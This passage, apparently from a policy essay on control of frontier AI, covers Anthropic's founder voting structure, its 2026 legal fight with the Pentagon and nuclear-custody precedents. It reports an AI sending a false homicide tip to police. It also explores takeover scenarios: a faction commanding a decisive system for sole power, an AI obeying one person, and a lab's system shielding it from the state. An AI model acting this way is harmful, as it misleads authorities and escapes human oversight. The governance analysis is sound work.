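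Founders who can't be outvoted can disappoint investors without losing control. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit. If the founders held back a model for a year, a fund that wanted the revenue could not replace directors to get it released. Founder control also makes a hostile takeover, which would give the buyer the company's AI, much harder. Investors pressed OpenAI's board to take Altman back in 2023. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that worried investors and clients then asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there, and its general counsel told them it couldn't.

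Anthropic's version also spreads the votes among seven people, who have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake. They have stayed together since they left OpenAI in 2020. If they can't reach a majority, their votes are divided in the same proportion as the votes of the ordinary shares. This could happen if one founder left and the other six split evenly. The public would then break the tie, although the founders own more than a fifth of the ordinary shares.

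Founders who are protected from investors still need money. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of the contracts. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. The company is growing very fast and has ample cash, but a founder who wanted to hold back the best model would still be thinking about those bills.

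The main argument against founder control is that nobody can remove the founders. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that their interests may differ from those of the founders and the Trust, and that the founders' votes don't depend on how much stock they own. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of his shares and keep his voting power. The Straits Times gives Meta as an example of founder control going wrong. Meta's management resisted shareholders' proposals on children's safety for years, and in August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue.

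When founders control an ordinary company, the danger is mainly that they will waste money or ignore a scandal. In a race for superintelligence, the votes that keep out impatient investors also block anyone trying to stop a founder who wants sole command. At Anthropic, the Trust could still act against such a founder through the directors, but only as long as his fellow founders and the employees refused to help him overrule it. Founder control is worth having while investors are the greater danger, but it becomes harder to defend as the company pulls ahead and needs their money less.

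The founders might also turn on one another, as in the coalition model. Libnanews reports that some decisions among them need more than a majority, and it would make sense for expulsion to be one of these. The share ends when fewer than three founders remain, so founders who expelled too many of the others would at least lose it.

### If one side held the credentials

If a chief executive and his head of security control the accounts and ignore an order to stop using the new model, a formal right to overrule them helps the other side only if it persuades someone who has a practical means of stopping them.

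A safety committee's ban on releasing a model would be fairly effective. The public would notice a forbidden release immediately, and business customers might refuse a product that the company's own committee had condemned. A ban on using the model internally would be much weaker, since a few people could break it for months without any outward sign.

A stock exchange listing helps the directors a little in such a dispute. US securities rules give a company four business days to report that its chief executive or a director has left, which makes it difficult to remove an inconvenient director secretly. Delaware's Court of Chancery can also decide quickly who validly holds an office, and it can order people to take specific actions as well as pay damages. A Legal 500 newsletter describes a case in which the court made the data company Verisk complete a $2.35 billion purchase that Verisk had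 tried to abandon, but it calls such orders rare. Someone could also change the passwords to a laboratory's systems before even a quick hearing took place.

A ruling would matter most to the companies that own the hardware. Google and Amazon hold Anthropic shares with almost no votes, but Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's. If two people each claimed to speak for Anthropic, the cloud companies would look to a board resolution or court order to decide whose instructions to follow. They could then lock out the other claimant without needing his credentials. Unless Google, Amazon and Anthropic's other suppliers all did so, he could move the system to one that still accepted his orders.

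Google, Meta and SpaceX run their AI largely in their own data centres, so no outside provider could cut off a rebellious executive. OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to stop because they rent data centres. Building their own would save them money but remove one of the few ways a board could enforce a decision.

The founders' votes at Anthropic are the rights most likely to survive, mainly because of the jobs the founders do. Financial Express lists Tom Brown as chief compute officer, Jared Kaplan as chief science officer and Sam McCandlish as chief architect. Christopher Olah leads the research on how models work internally, which might reveal a hidden loyalty in a model. The Trust has no one in a comparable job. A dispute between the Trust and all seven founders would probably end quickly in the founders' favour. If the founders split four to three, the four would have the votes, but the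 three might include the people who run the chips and the training.

The right to sue is the slowest check and the one most dependent on courts, which a decisive lead would weaken. Delaware lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue directors for neglecting its public purpose if they own at least 2% of its stock, which is $25 billion at OpenAI's latest reported valuation of $1.25 trillion. In a listed company $2 million of stock is enough, so a few Anthropic employees could now sue together. People who own no shares cannot sue under this law. OpenAI's agreement with California may be more useful to them, because an attorney general can go to court to defend a charity's purpose.

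| Developer | Who appoints directors | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can halt a model | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation | The commercial company's directors | Altman or the directors; the Safety and Security Committee for releases | Attorneys general; shareholders with 2% |
| Anthropic | The Trust for four seats; in effect the founders for three | A majority of the directors | The chief executive or a majority of the directors; the prospectus leaves the final say unclear | Shareholders with 2% or $2 million of stock |
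| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, if they agree | Pichai can remove Hassabis; Alphabet's directors can remove Pichai | Hassabis, Pichai or Alphabet's directors | Alphabet's shareholders |
| xAI | Musk | SpaceX's directors, whom Musk can replace | Musk | SpaceX's shareholders |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | The directors, whom Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg | Meta's shareholders |

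## Government against laboratory

A government can overrule a laboratory without owning shares in it or sitting on its board. The United States government tried to do so in 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for two purposes. Claude was far from being a decisive system, and the Pentagon could buy similar models from Anthropic's rivals. But both sides had to give the courts emails and sworn statements, so outsiders know more about this dispute than about most fights inside laboratories.

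### Two uses and a deadline

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the department and Anthropic signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

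In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that lawmakers didn't foresee, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

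Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, if it didn't accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The threats conflicted, because the second treated as essential a company that the first treated as too dangerous to use.

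Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments that depended on it six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from doing any business with Anthropic. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had stopped using Claude or started to phase it out. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

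Afterwards, on 2 March, Michael called Anthropic a hostile party in a four-page memo, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had been negotiating with Anthropic in private, fairly successfully, while punishing it in public.

### Two courts, two statutes

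The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different statutes, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. In California, Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the first designation on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The judges didn't want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

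The government first argued that Anthropic might keep a back door into Claude and disable it during an operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic can't see, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before using. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still objected that it no longer trusted Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judge Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, without the notice and hearing the constitution requires, under a statute that didn't cover it.

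Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, focused on training, through which Anthropic could make a defence system fail without any back door. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, he cited restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude, which had stopped it from doing what some government users asked. He wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude would "fail to engage".

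Lin was right about the finished model. The Pentagon did not explain in its record why its own tests would miss a trained refusal, and Anthropic had stated its two limits openly, which is very different from hiding a loyalty. Katsas had a point about the next model, though, because tests would reveal less about how a much more capable system might behave in a rare situation, and its developer would have more power over its buyer.

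Both rulings can stand because the two statutes define a supply chain risk differently. The statute before Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, refers to "any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate it. Anthropic's lawyers complain that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so that a supplier's motives don't matter, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. An American company that openly limits its own product is hard to call an adversary, but it does count as a person under the second statute.

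The findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin decided that officials acted to punish criticism, while Katsas decided that they acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The judges reviewed different designations, but the same department issued both in the same week on the same facts.

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin also set aside the orders nine agencies had used to carry out Trump's directive. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a note by the law firm Wiley, government lawyers had already described a narrower restriction than Hegseth's. They told Lin that contractors could use Claude for other customers, and that the designation before her wouldn't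 even stop them from writing military software with it.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government urged the judges on 18 November to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by late November. In California, the government had 60 days, until 26 October, to appeal. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026), written after the September ruling, mentions no further action there.

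### Who should decide

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the case for the government by arguing that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public. Voters can't remove Anthropic's founders as they can a president. A supplier that can withhold or change a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates a danger in battle even if it never intends sabotage. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had asked for any other part in operations. Still, even one such call would put a private executive between an elected commander and the armed forces when there is no time to argue.

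Anthropic's case begins with its knowledge of how its model fails. Manufacturers can normally refuse to sell a product for a purpose they think it is unfit for. Allowing "all lawful uses" also leaves the executive branch to judge what is lawful until a court says otherwise, and the law is well behind the technology. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order they believe is illegal, but as AI takes over their work, suppliers may be among the few still able to refuse. The Pentagon also had an easy remedy. Lin wrote in March that it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. In a September dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being branded a security threat.

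The government's argument is a good reason not to buy a weapon whose seller restricts its use, but it doesn't justify trying to cut the seller off from other customers. Anthropic's argument supports its right to refuse, and its refusal did the country little harm while OpenAI was ready to sell the Pentagon something similar. If one laboratory had the only decisive system, its refusal would determine what the whole country could do. Officials would have no other supplier, so they would have to accept the laboratory's conditions or take the system from it. Neither court had to consider that situation.

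### The state's other instruments

Buying power alone gave the Pentagon little leverage. Its 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026. Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic was far more dangerous to the company because it applied pressure through the Pentagon's other suppliers. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* points out that officials chose a rarely used law when they could have wound down the relationship normally.

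Licensing can affect every customer at once. The United States requires no general licence to train or run an advanced model, but exporters of sensitive technology need permission. In June 2026, within four months of the break with the Pentagon, the government used export restrictions on Claude Fable 5 to interrupt a new product without relying on the military's contracts.

Export rules do little to restrict a model that an American laboratory keeps in the country for its own use. They could still change who uses it, because American law treats showing controlled technology to some foreign citizens as an export, even inside the United States. A strict rule could therefore bar many of the laboratory's researchers from the model while its executives keep access.

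The government has gone less far in compelling laboratories. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Hegseth threatened to go much further but never did, so no court has decided whether the Act could force a company to supply a model on terms it had rejected. Ordering a company to hand over an existing model would be fairly simple, but training a new one without the two limits would require researchers, who could resign.

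The US government could also take over the laboratory, as it did the railways from the end of 1917 to 1920. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court made him give them back because no law authorised the seizure. A president who wanted to nationalise a laboratory would need either Congress to authorise it or enough time to make a later court ruling irrelevant.

Most proposals for AI stop short of government ownership of the laboratories. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the laboratories working for it much as defence contractors do. In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, but proposed funding it through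 long-term contracts with private companies.

*AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman has suggested giving the government 5% of OpenAI through a sovereign wealth fund. The plan is preliminary and would probably need an act of Congress. The stake would be worth about $62 billion at OpenAI's latest reported valuation, but it would give the government very little control because the OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors. Anthropic has also pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and Elon Musk has promised every American child a share of SpaceX. These gifts would not give recipients a say in how the companies use their models.

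### The accord of September 2026

Four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

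The companies were also working on a body of their own to set and police standards. As of 20 October, the latest date for which VandeHei and Allen give its status, the six were developing different versions of a plan to regulate themselves, and perhaps one another, outside formal government monitoring. VandeHei and Allen report that Trump had approved the basic framework because he didn't want new regulations.

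By then, Anthropic had disclosed that its AI sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and interacted improperly with government websites, and the White House had responded by also demanding that companies report such incidents and repair the harm. Its Super Intelligence Force warned that this was "not optional". A company that remembered February might obey without asking what legal basis the warning had.

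The accord could strengthen directors and safety staff against a chief executive if the committee and the auditor are independent and can see models the company uses only internally. Rival companies would also inspect one another strictly, since each would like to know what the others have. But a laboratory that pulled far ahead would have good reason to stop letting rivals in, and could do so because the scheme is voluntary. The government could then threaten it with the instruments it used earlier in the year, if they still worked. Amodei's proposals of 30 November would write some of the same checks into law, which would at least make leaving the scheme an offence.

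### What each side lacks

Acting on two social media posts, officials removed Claude from much of the government in about a week. Lin's injunction came 27 days after the posts. Anthropic could withstand the delay because its other customers were still paying and its models were still improving. If a laboratory were a few weeks from a decisive advantage, a government could change who won by shutting off the laboratory's data centres for 27 days, and a court ruling in the laboratory's favour might come too late. A company therefore commands its system only as long as the state tolerates it, unless the system has become strong enough to protect the company from the state.

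The state has a different weakness, which is that its copies of a model don't improve with time and it needs the laboratory's staff to train their successors. In practice, the Pentagon already commanded the copies of Claude on its own systems, because Anthropic could neither switch them off nor see what users asked them to do. The two restrictions were only promises in a contract. Even so, Trump wanted Anthropic's help for six months and threatened to prosecute if he didn't get it.

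The government soon wanted Anthropic's next model. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would provide the restricted Mythos model for defensive work. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump vowed never to do business with Anthropic again, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed how they might cooperate on the model. Around the same time, the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it.

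A government that seized a winning laboratory would get the weights, the buildings and perhaps the chips. It would start with the best system in the world, but its lead would shrink if the researchers left and rebuilt the system elsewhere. To find out whether the system was safe and whom it obeyed, the government would have to rely on people it had just coerced. Officials who believe a company is hostile enough to sabotage its model would be reckless to confiscate that model and rely on it. Hegseth's two threats in February, to compel a supplier and to call it a security risk, would have raised this problem.

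As AI improves, a government taking over a laboratory would depend less on its staff. A system that can do AI research could replace those who left, and the state would then need only the weights, the hardware and a few people able to check the system's loyalty. Over the same period, the laboratory's position might also get stronger if its system could defend it against hacking, legal action and eventually military force. It isn't obvious which side would gain faster, because governments start with much more force but laboratories will have the new system first.

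### A merger or a fight

A fight between the government and the laboratory would damage something both want, so they should usually prefer a deal. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why states in this position sometimes fight anyway. They may misjudge each other's strength, or a coming shift in power may prevent one side from credibly promising to keep a deal.

Suppose a laboratory's system will become decisive next year, and commanding it will then be worth 100. If the state tries to seize the laboratory today, it has an 80% chance of success, but if it succeeds, the staff will scatter and the system will be worth only 40. If the attempt fails, the laboratory keeps the 100. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 5. The state can expect 0.8 × 40 − 5 = 27, and the laboratory 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15. Both would do better under any agreement that gives the state more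 than 27 and the laboratory more than 15.

The agreement also has to last. Suppose that by next year the system protects the laboratory so well that a seizure would succeed only 20% of the time. The laboratory could then reopen the deal and demand at least what it expects from a fight, 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75, which leaves the state at most 25. Officials who foresee this do better to seize the laboratory now, for 27, even though the fight wastes more than half the prize. They would accept a deal if it gave them something today that the laboratory couldn't take back, such as their own people holding half the keys needed to train or run the system.

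Staff who are hard to replace also make a merger more likely. If AI could do their work, the seized system might be worth 95 to the state, and a seizure today would bring it 71. The laboratory would then have to offer more than two and a half times as much to prevent a seizure as it does while the state needs its staff. So a laboratory that expects to automate its research gets better terms by settling early. A foreign rival close behind also gives both sides a reason to settle, because it gains from any time they spend fighting each other. The laboratory may resist giving up keys because the state's promises are subject to the same commitment problem.

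The numbers are invented, and real officials may not calculate like this. In February, pride also seems to have mattered. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", although its private emails were polite and it had offered to help its replacement. Public disputes between leaders are harder to settle because each side has to be seen to win.

Personal ties make mergers easier. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel to advise the Pentagon on future military technology. Musk leads it with Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). They work under Emil Michael, the official who wrote the memo against Anthropic. Three watchdog groups have sued over the panel's secrecy, and in November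 a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the project, says taking part brings no advantage in winning contracts. The panel is advisory and gives Musk no command, and no public evidence shows that it will lead to more. But he controls SpaceX and xAI, so he could commit a laboratory to a partnership by himself. A deal of that size at Anthropic would need at least the agreement of its directors, and its staff would have to tolerate it.

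Both sides are likely to be divided. While OpenAI's leaders were selling to the Pentagon, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. In the government, Michael was close to a contract when Hegseth made the designation formal, and some agencies adopted Mythos while the Pentagon was removing Claude. A merger might therefore begin as a private bargain between one faction from each side. A chief executive who feared his board could offer officials exclusive access to the system in return for protection, while safety staff who feared him could offer evidence in return for an inspection. The faction that reached the officials first would probably shape what they believed about the other.

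## Rivalry inside the state: the nuclear precedent and the agencies now

Once a government held a decisive AI system, its agencies would still have to settle which of them commanded it. The closest precedent is the atomic bomb, which officials in both Washington and Moscow competed to control after 1945.

### The American argument over custody

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and many officers expected to keep them. In 1946 Congress rejected a bill that would have let serving officers help run the atomic programme. Instead it passed the Atomic Energy Act, which put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of developing, making and storing nuclear weapons. The armed forces got a liaison committee, and the president could transfer weapons to them if he thought national defence required it.

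*History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), is the Pentagon's own account of what happened next. It was top secret and has since been partly declassified. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the nuclear stockpile at the end of 1946. In April 1947, President Truman learned that the stockpile held about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and that no team was competent to assemble them.

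In 1948 the armed services argued in a memorandum that they should have custody of atomic bombs. They wanted a single chain of command from the president to the units that would fight, because they thought divided control would cause confusion. They also argued that soldiers who would have to use the bomb in battle needed experience handling it, and that in an emergency there might be no time to collect it from civilians. Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, answered that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to look after, and that scientists learned how to improve them by inspecting them. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, refused to give way. Supporters of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had also argued that such a weapon belonged with civilians who answered directly to the president.

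In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, and Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe without their bombs. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, asked him on 21 July to hand over the stockpile, and Truman refused. He cited public policy, the close link between custody and research, the efficiency of the existing system and the state of the world. According to Forrestal, he also said that he might reconsider after the autumn elections.

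The Commission already had little physical control over the weapons in its custody. By 1950 it had 11 people at one storage site, where the armed forces had about 500 guarding, inspecting and maintaining the weapons. The 11 could not have stopped the 500 from taking a bomb. Their authority depended on the soldiers' respect for the law, and in 1951 at least one commissioner called custody "an empty concept".

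The design of the weapons gave the civilians a better hold on them. An early bomb had a separate capsule of nuclear material and could not produce a nuclear explosion without it. In 1950 Truman let the armed forces take the other parts overseas while the Commission kept the capsules, so neither side could use the bomb alone. The next year he gave up part of this arrangement by sending some capsules to Guam. Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, had expected to advise Truman on any such request, but Truman had already decided by the time he called Dean to the White House.

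| Year | What the armed forces held | What stayed outside their control |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Nothing, except briefly for training | The whole stockpile |
| 1950 | The non-nuclear parts of some bombs | All the capsules |
| 1951 | A few complete bombs | The other capsules |
| 1955 | Many complete weapons | Weapons above 600 kilotons, and a reserve |
| 1959 | Every deployed weapon | A reserve of about 18% of the stockpile |
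| 1967 | Every finished weapon | The codes for weapons with locks, if higher command kept them |

President Eisenhower wanted the Atomic Energy Commission to keep custody of the most powerful weapons even when they were on military bases and ships. This put civilian custodians aboard warships, and the Pentagon complained that their presence might reveal to an enemy what the ships were carrying. In 1956 the Commission solved the problem by appointing the ships' captains and base commanders as its custodians, so the officers who might use the weapons were also guarding them on the civilians' behalf.

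A rule introduced in 1956 weakened civilian custody further. A practice alert the year before had revealed serious delays in handing over weapons, so the rule let a senior commander transfer all of the Commission's finished weapons to the forces by declaring a defence emergency. One commander could have ended civilian custody just when a dispute over using the weapons was most likely. A revision in 1960 required an order from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) or someone above them.

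Changes in weapon design also made custody harder to divide. Newer weapons were sealed units with no capsule to withhold, and missiles that had to launch within minutes needed their warheads already mounted. By 1959, when Eisenhower transferred all deployed weapons, the stockpile had grown to about 12,300.

### The locks

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had the legal right to know what the Pentagon was doing with nuclear weapons. In late 1960 some of its members toured NATO bases and found American warheads already loaded on allied aircraft, with American guards standing by. They doubted this was legal, complained that the Pentagon had not told them, and recommended coded locks on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until his officials had begun planning the locks. The Joint Chiefs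 objected that the weapons were safe enough and that no device could make them both safer and quicker to use.

On 6 June 1962, in *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962), Kennedy ordered the locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, whether American or allied forces held them. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told him that installing the locks would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. The main type was an electromechanical lock that kept a weapon from working until someone entered the right number.

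Wiesner listed four purposes for a lock, each harder to achieve than the one before. It could stop a single deranged person, meet the legal requirement of American control, prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis, or make the weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it. He thought the available locks would deter unauthorised use by troops. Defeating a group that had seized the weapon and had time to work on it would require the weapon to destroy itself when someone tampered with the lock.

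Under custody alone, the president had to choose between readiness and control. With a lock, he could give soldiers the weapon and keep the number that opened it. Wiesner also pointed out that any level of command could hold the number, including the American officer guarding the weapon, so a president who needed speed could release the number and return to the old arrangement. The lock therefore did not settle who should decide, and a president could easily change his mind.

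The locks also depended on who set the codes. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years so that the locks could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) concluded that by 1961 the Pentagon had "won its battle for custody" but would soon lose the one for control. Once the weapons had locks, the civilians had much less reason to fight for custody. In 1966 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Glenn Seaborg, himself proposed giving up its last 1,800 weapons, about 6% of the stockpile, which would eliminate 36 jobs. President Johnson agreed in February 1967. Peter Feaver's *Guarding the guardians*, a study of civilian control of these weapons, calls the system of the 1940s "assertive control",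 because civilians restrained the military by taking part in its operations. The alternative is to delegate and trust the officers, and the locks allowed presidents to combine the two.

### Why the bomb did not save Beria

Lavrenti Beria had much more power over the Soviet bomb than any American official had over the American one. In August 1945 Stalin put him in charge of the Special Committee that ran the atomic project. At the time, Beria also headed the interior ministry, whose prison camps supplied much of the labour. The project tested its first bomb four years later. When Stalin died in March 1953, Beria kept the atomic project and took over an enlarged interior ministry, which included the secret police and had its own troops.

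On 26 June Beria's colleagues in the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling body, arrested him at a meeting in the Kremlin. Nikita Khrushchev had secretly won over Georgy Malenkov, the premier, and several others. Army officers led by Marshal Zhukov were waiting nearby. Their memoirs disagree about the details, but by several accounts the defence minister brought some of them in by car because Beria's men controlled the gates. A special court sentenced Beria to death in December.

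The Presidium abolished the Special Committee on the day of Beria's arrest and gave the project to a new Ministry of Medium Machine Building. Vyacheslav Malyshev became the minister, several of Beria's senior managers moved there, and Igor Kurchatov continued to lead the science. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear weapon on 12 August, 47 days after the arrest.

Beria's colleagues even used his control of the programme as evidence against him. At a Central Committee meeting in July, they accused him of arranging that test without consulting them. According to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Avraami Zavenyagin, one of the project's chiefs, testified that Beria had crossed out Malenkov's name on the decree and signed it himself.

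He could not use the bomb against the men who arrested him. Exploding one would have required technicians and probably an aircrew, and the target would have been the city he was in. He also could not make the project's experts defend him. They worked for the state and had probably obeyed him more from fear than from loyalty. Because they could continue without him, his colleagues could remove him without losing the bomb.

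The other leaders feared Beria's police. The army was their natural ally because it had suffered badly from the police under Stalin and was the only force able to confront them. In the coalition model, too, the strongest member is in most danger when he is just short of a majority.

An AI system that obeyed Beria personally might have saved him. Khrushchev had to approach his colleagues one at a time, and a system that read their messages and tracked their cars could have detected the plot. Beria's police were supposed to do the same, but officers can miss a plot or keep quiet until they see who wins. A system could also have kept following his orders after the arrest, and if nobody else could instruct it, the Presidium would have risked losing it by killing him.

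If the system had instead obeyed whoever chaired the Special Committee, the Presidium could have appointed a new chairman and commanded it through him by evening. Control therefore depends largely on whether a system obeys a person or an office, and on who can replace the officeholder. Beria's colleagues would have had good reason to insist, while they still could, that the system obey the office, and he would have had good reason to tell them that it already did.

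### What a bomb cannot do

Nuclear weapons spend almost all their time in storage, so a custodian can lock them up without disrupting anyone's work. People would use a decisive AI system all day, mostly for ordinary work, and requiring a code for each use would either stop that work or become a formality. The nearest equivalent to Wiesner's coded lock would cover only rarer and more dangerous acts, such as retraining the system or giving it control of weapons. Somebody would have to decide which acts to lock, and a user might get the same result through a series of permitted ones.

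A stolen warhead is missing from the stockpile and still has its lock, whereas a thief can copy model weights without anything going missing and then remove a software lock from the copy. Locks built into the chips would be harder to avoid, but a faction that held the data centre would have plenty of time to work on them. Wiesner thought his equipment could not fully handle that situation.

The bomb was also little help in governing, since it could not write speeches, watch officials or replace those who resigned. It did not deter the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin in June 1948, when the United States was the only nuclear power. An agency that lost the argument over custody of the bomb lost some influence and money, so the Pentagon could keep asking every year or two. An agency that expected a rival to gain lasting power from an AI system would be less patient.

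Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy decided disputes over nuclear weapons from outside the two rival sides, and both sides accepted their decisions. In a struggle over AI, the president might be a contender himself. A lock cannot stop someone who is entitled to the code, and the nuclear locks were never meant to stop the president.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The United States has no equivalent of the 1946 Act for AI. The nearest thing to a central authority is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Its name overstates its task. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that an order of 29 September directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and that the two terms mean the same thing for now.

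Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. He is a corporate lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which relies on press reports of the charter, lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against Anthropic. Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth are members. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is also a member.

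The Force met for the first time in mid-October and adopted its charter. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Force asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". The Force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. One question in the charter is whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards.

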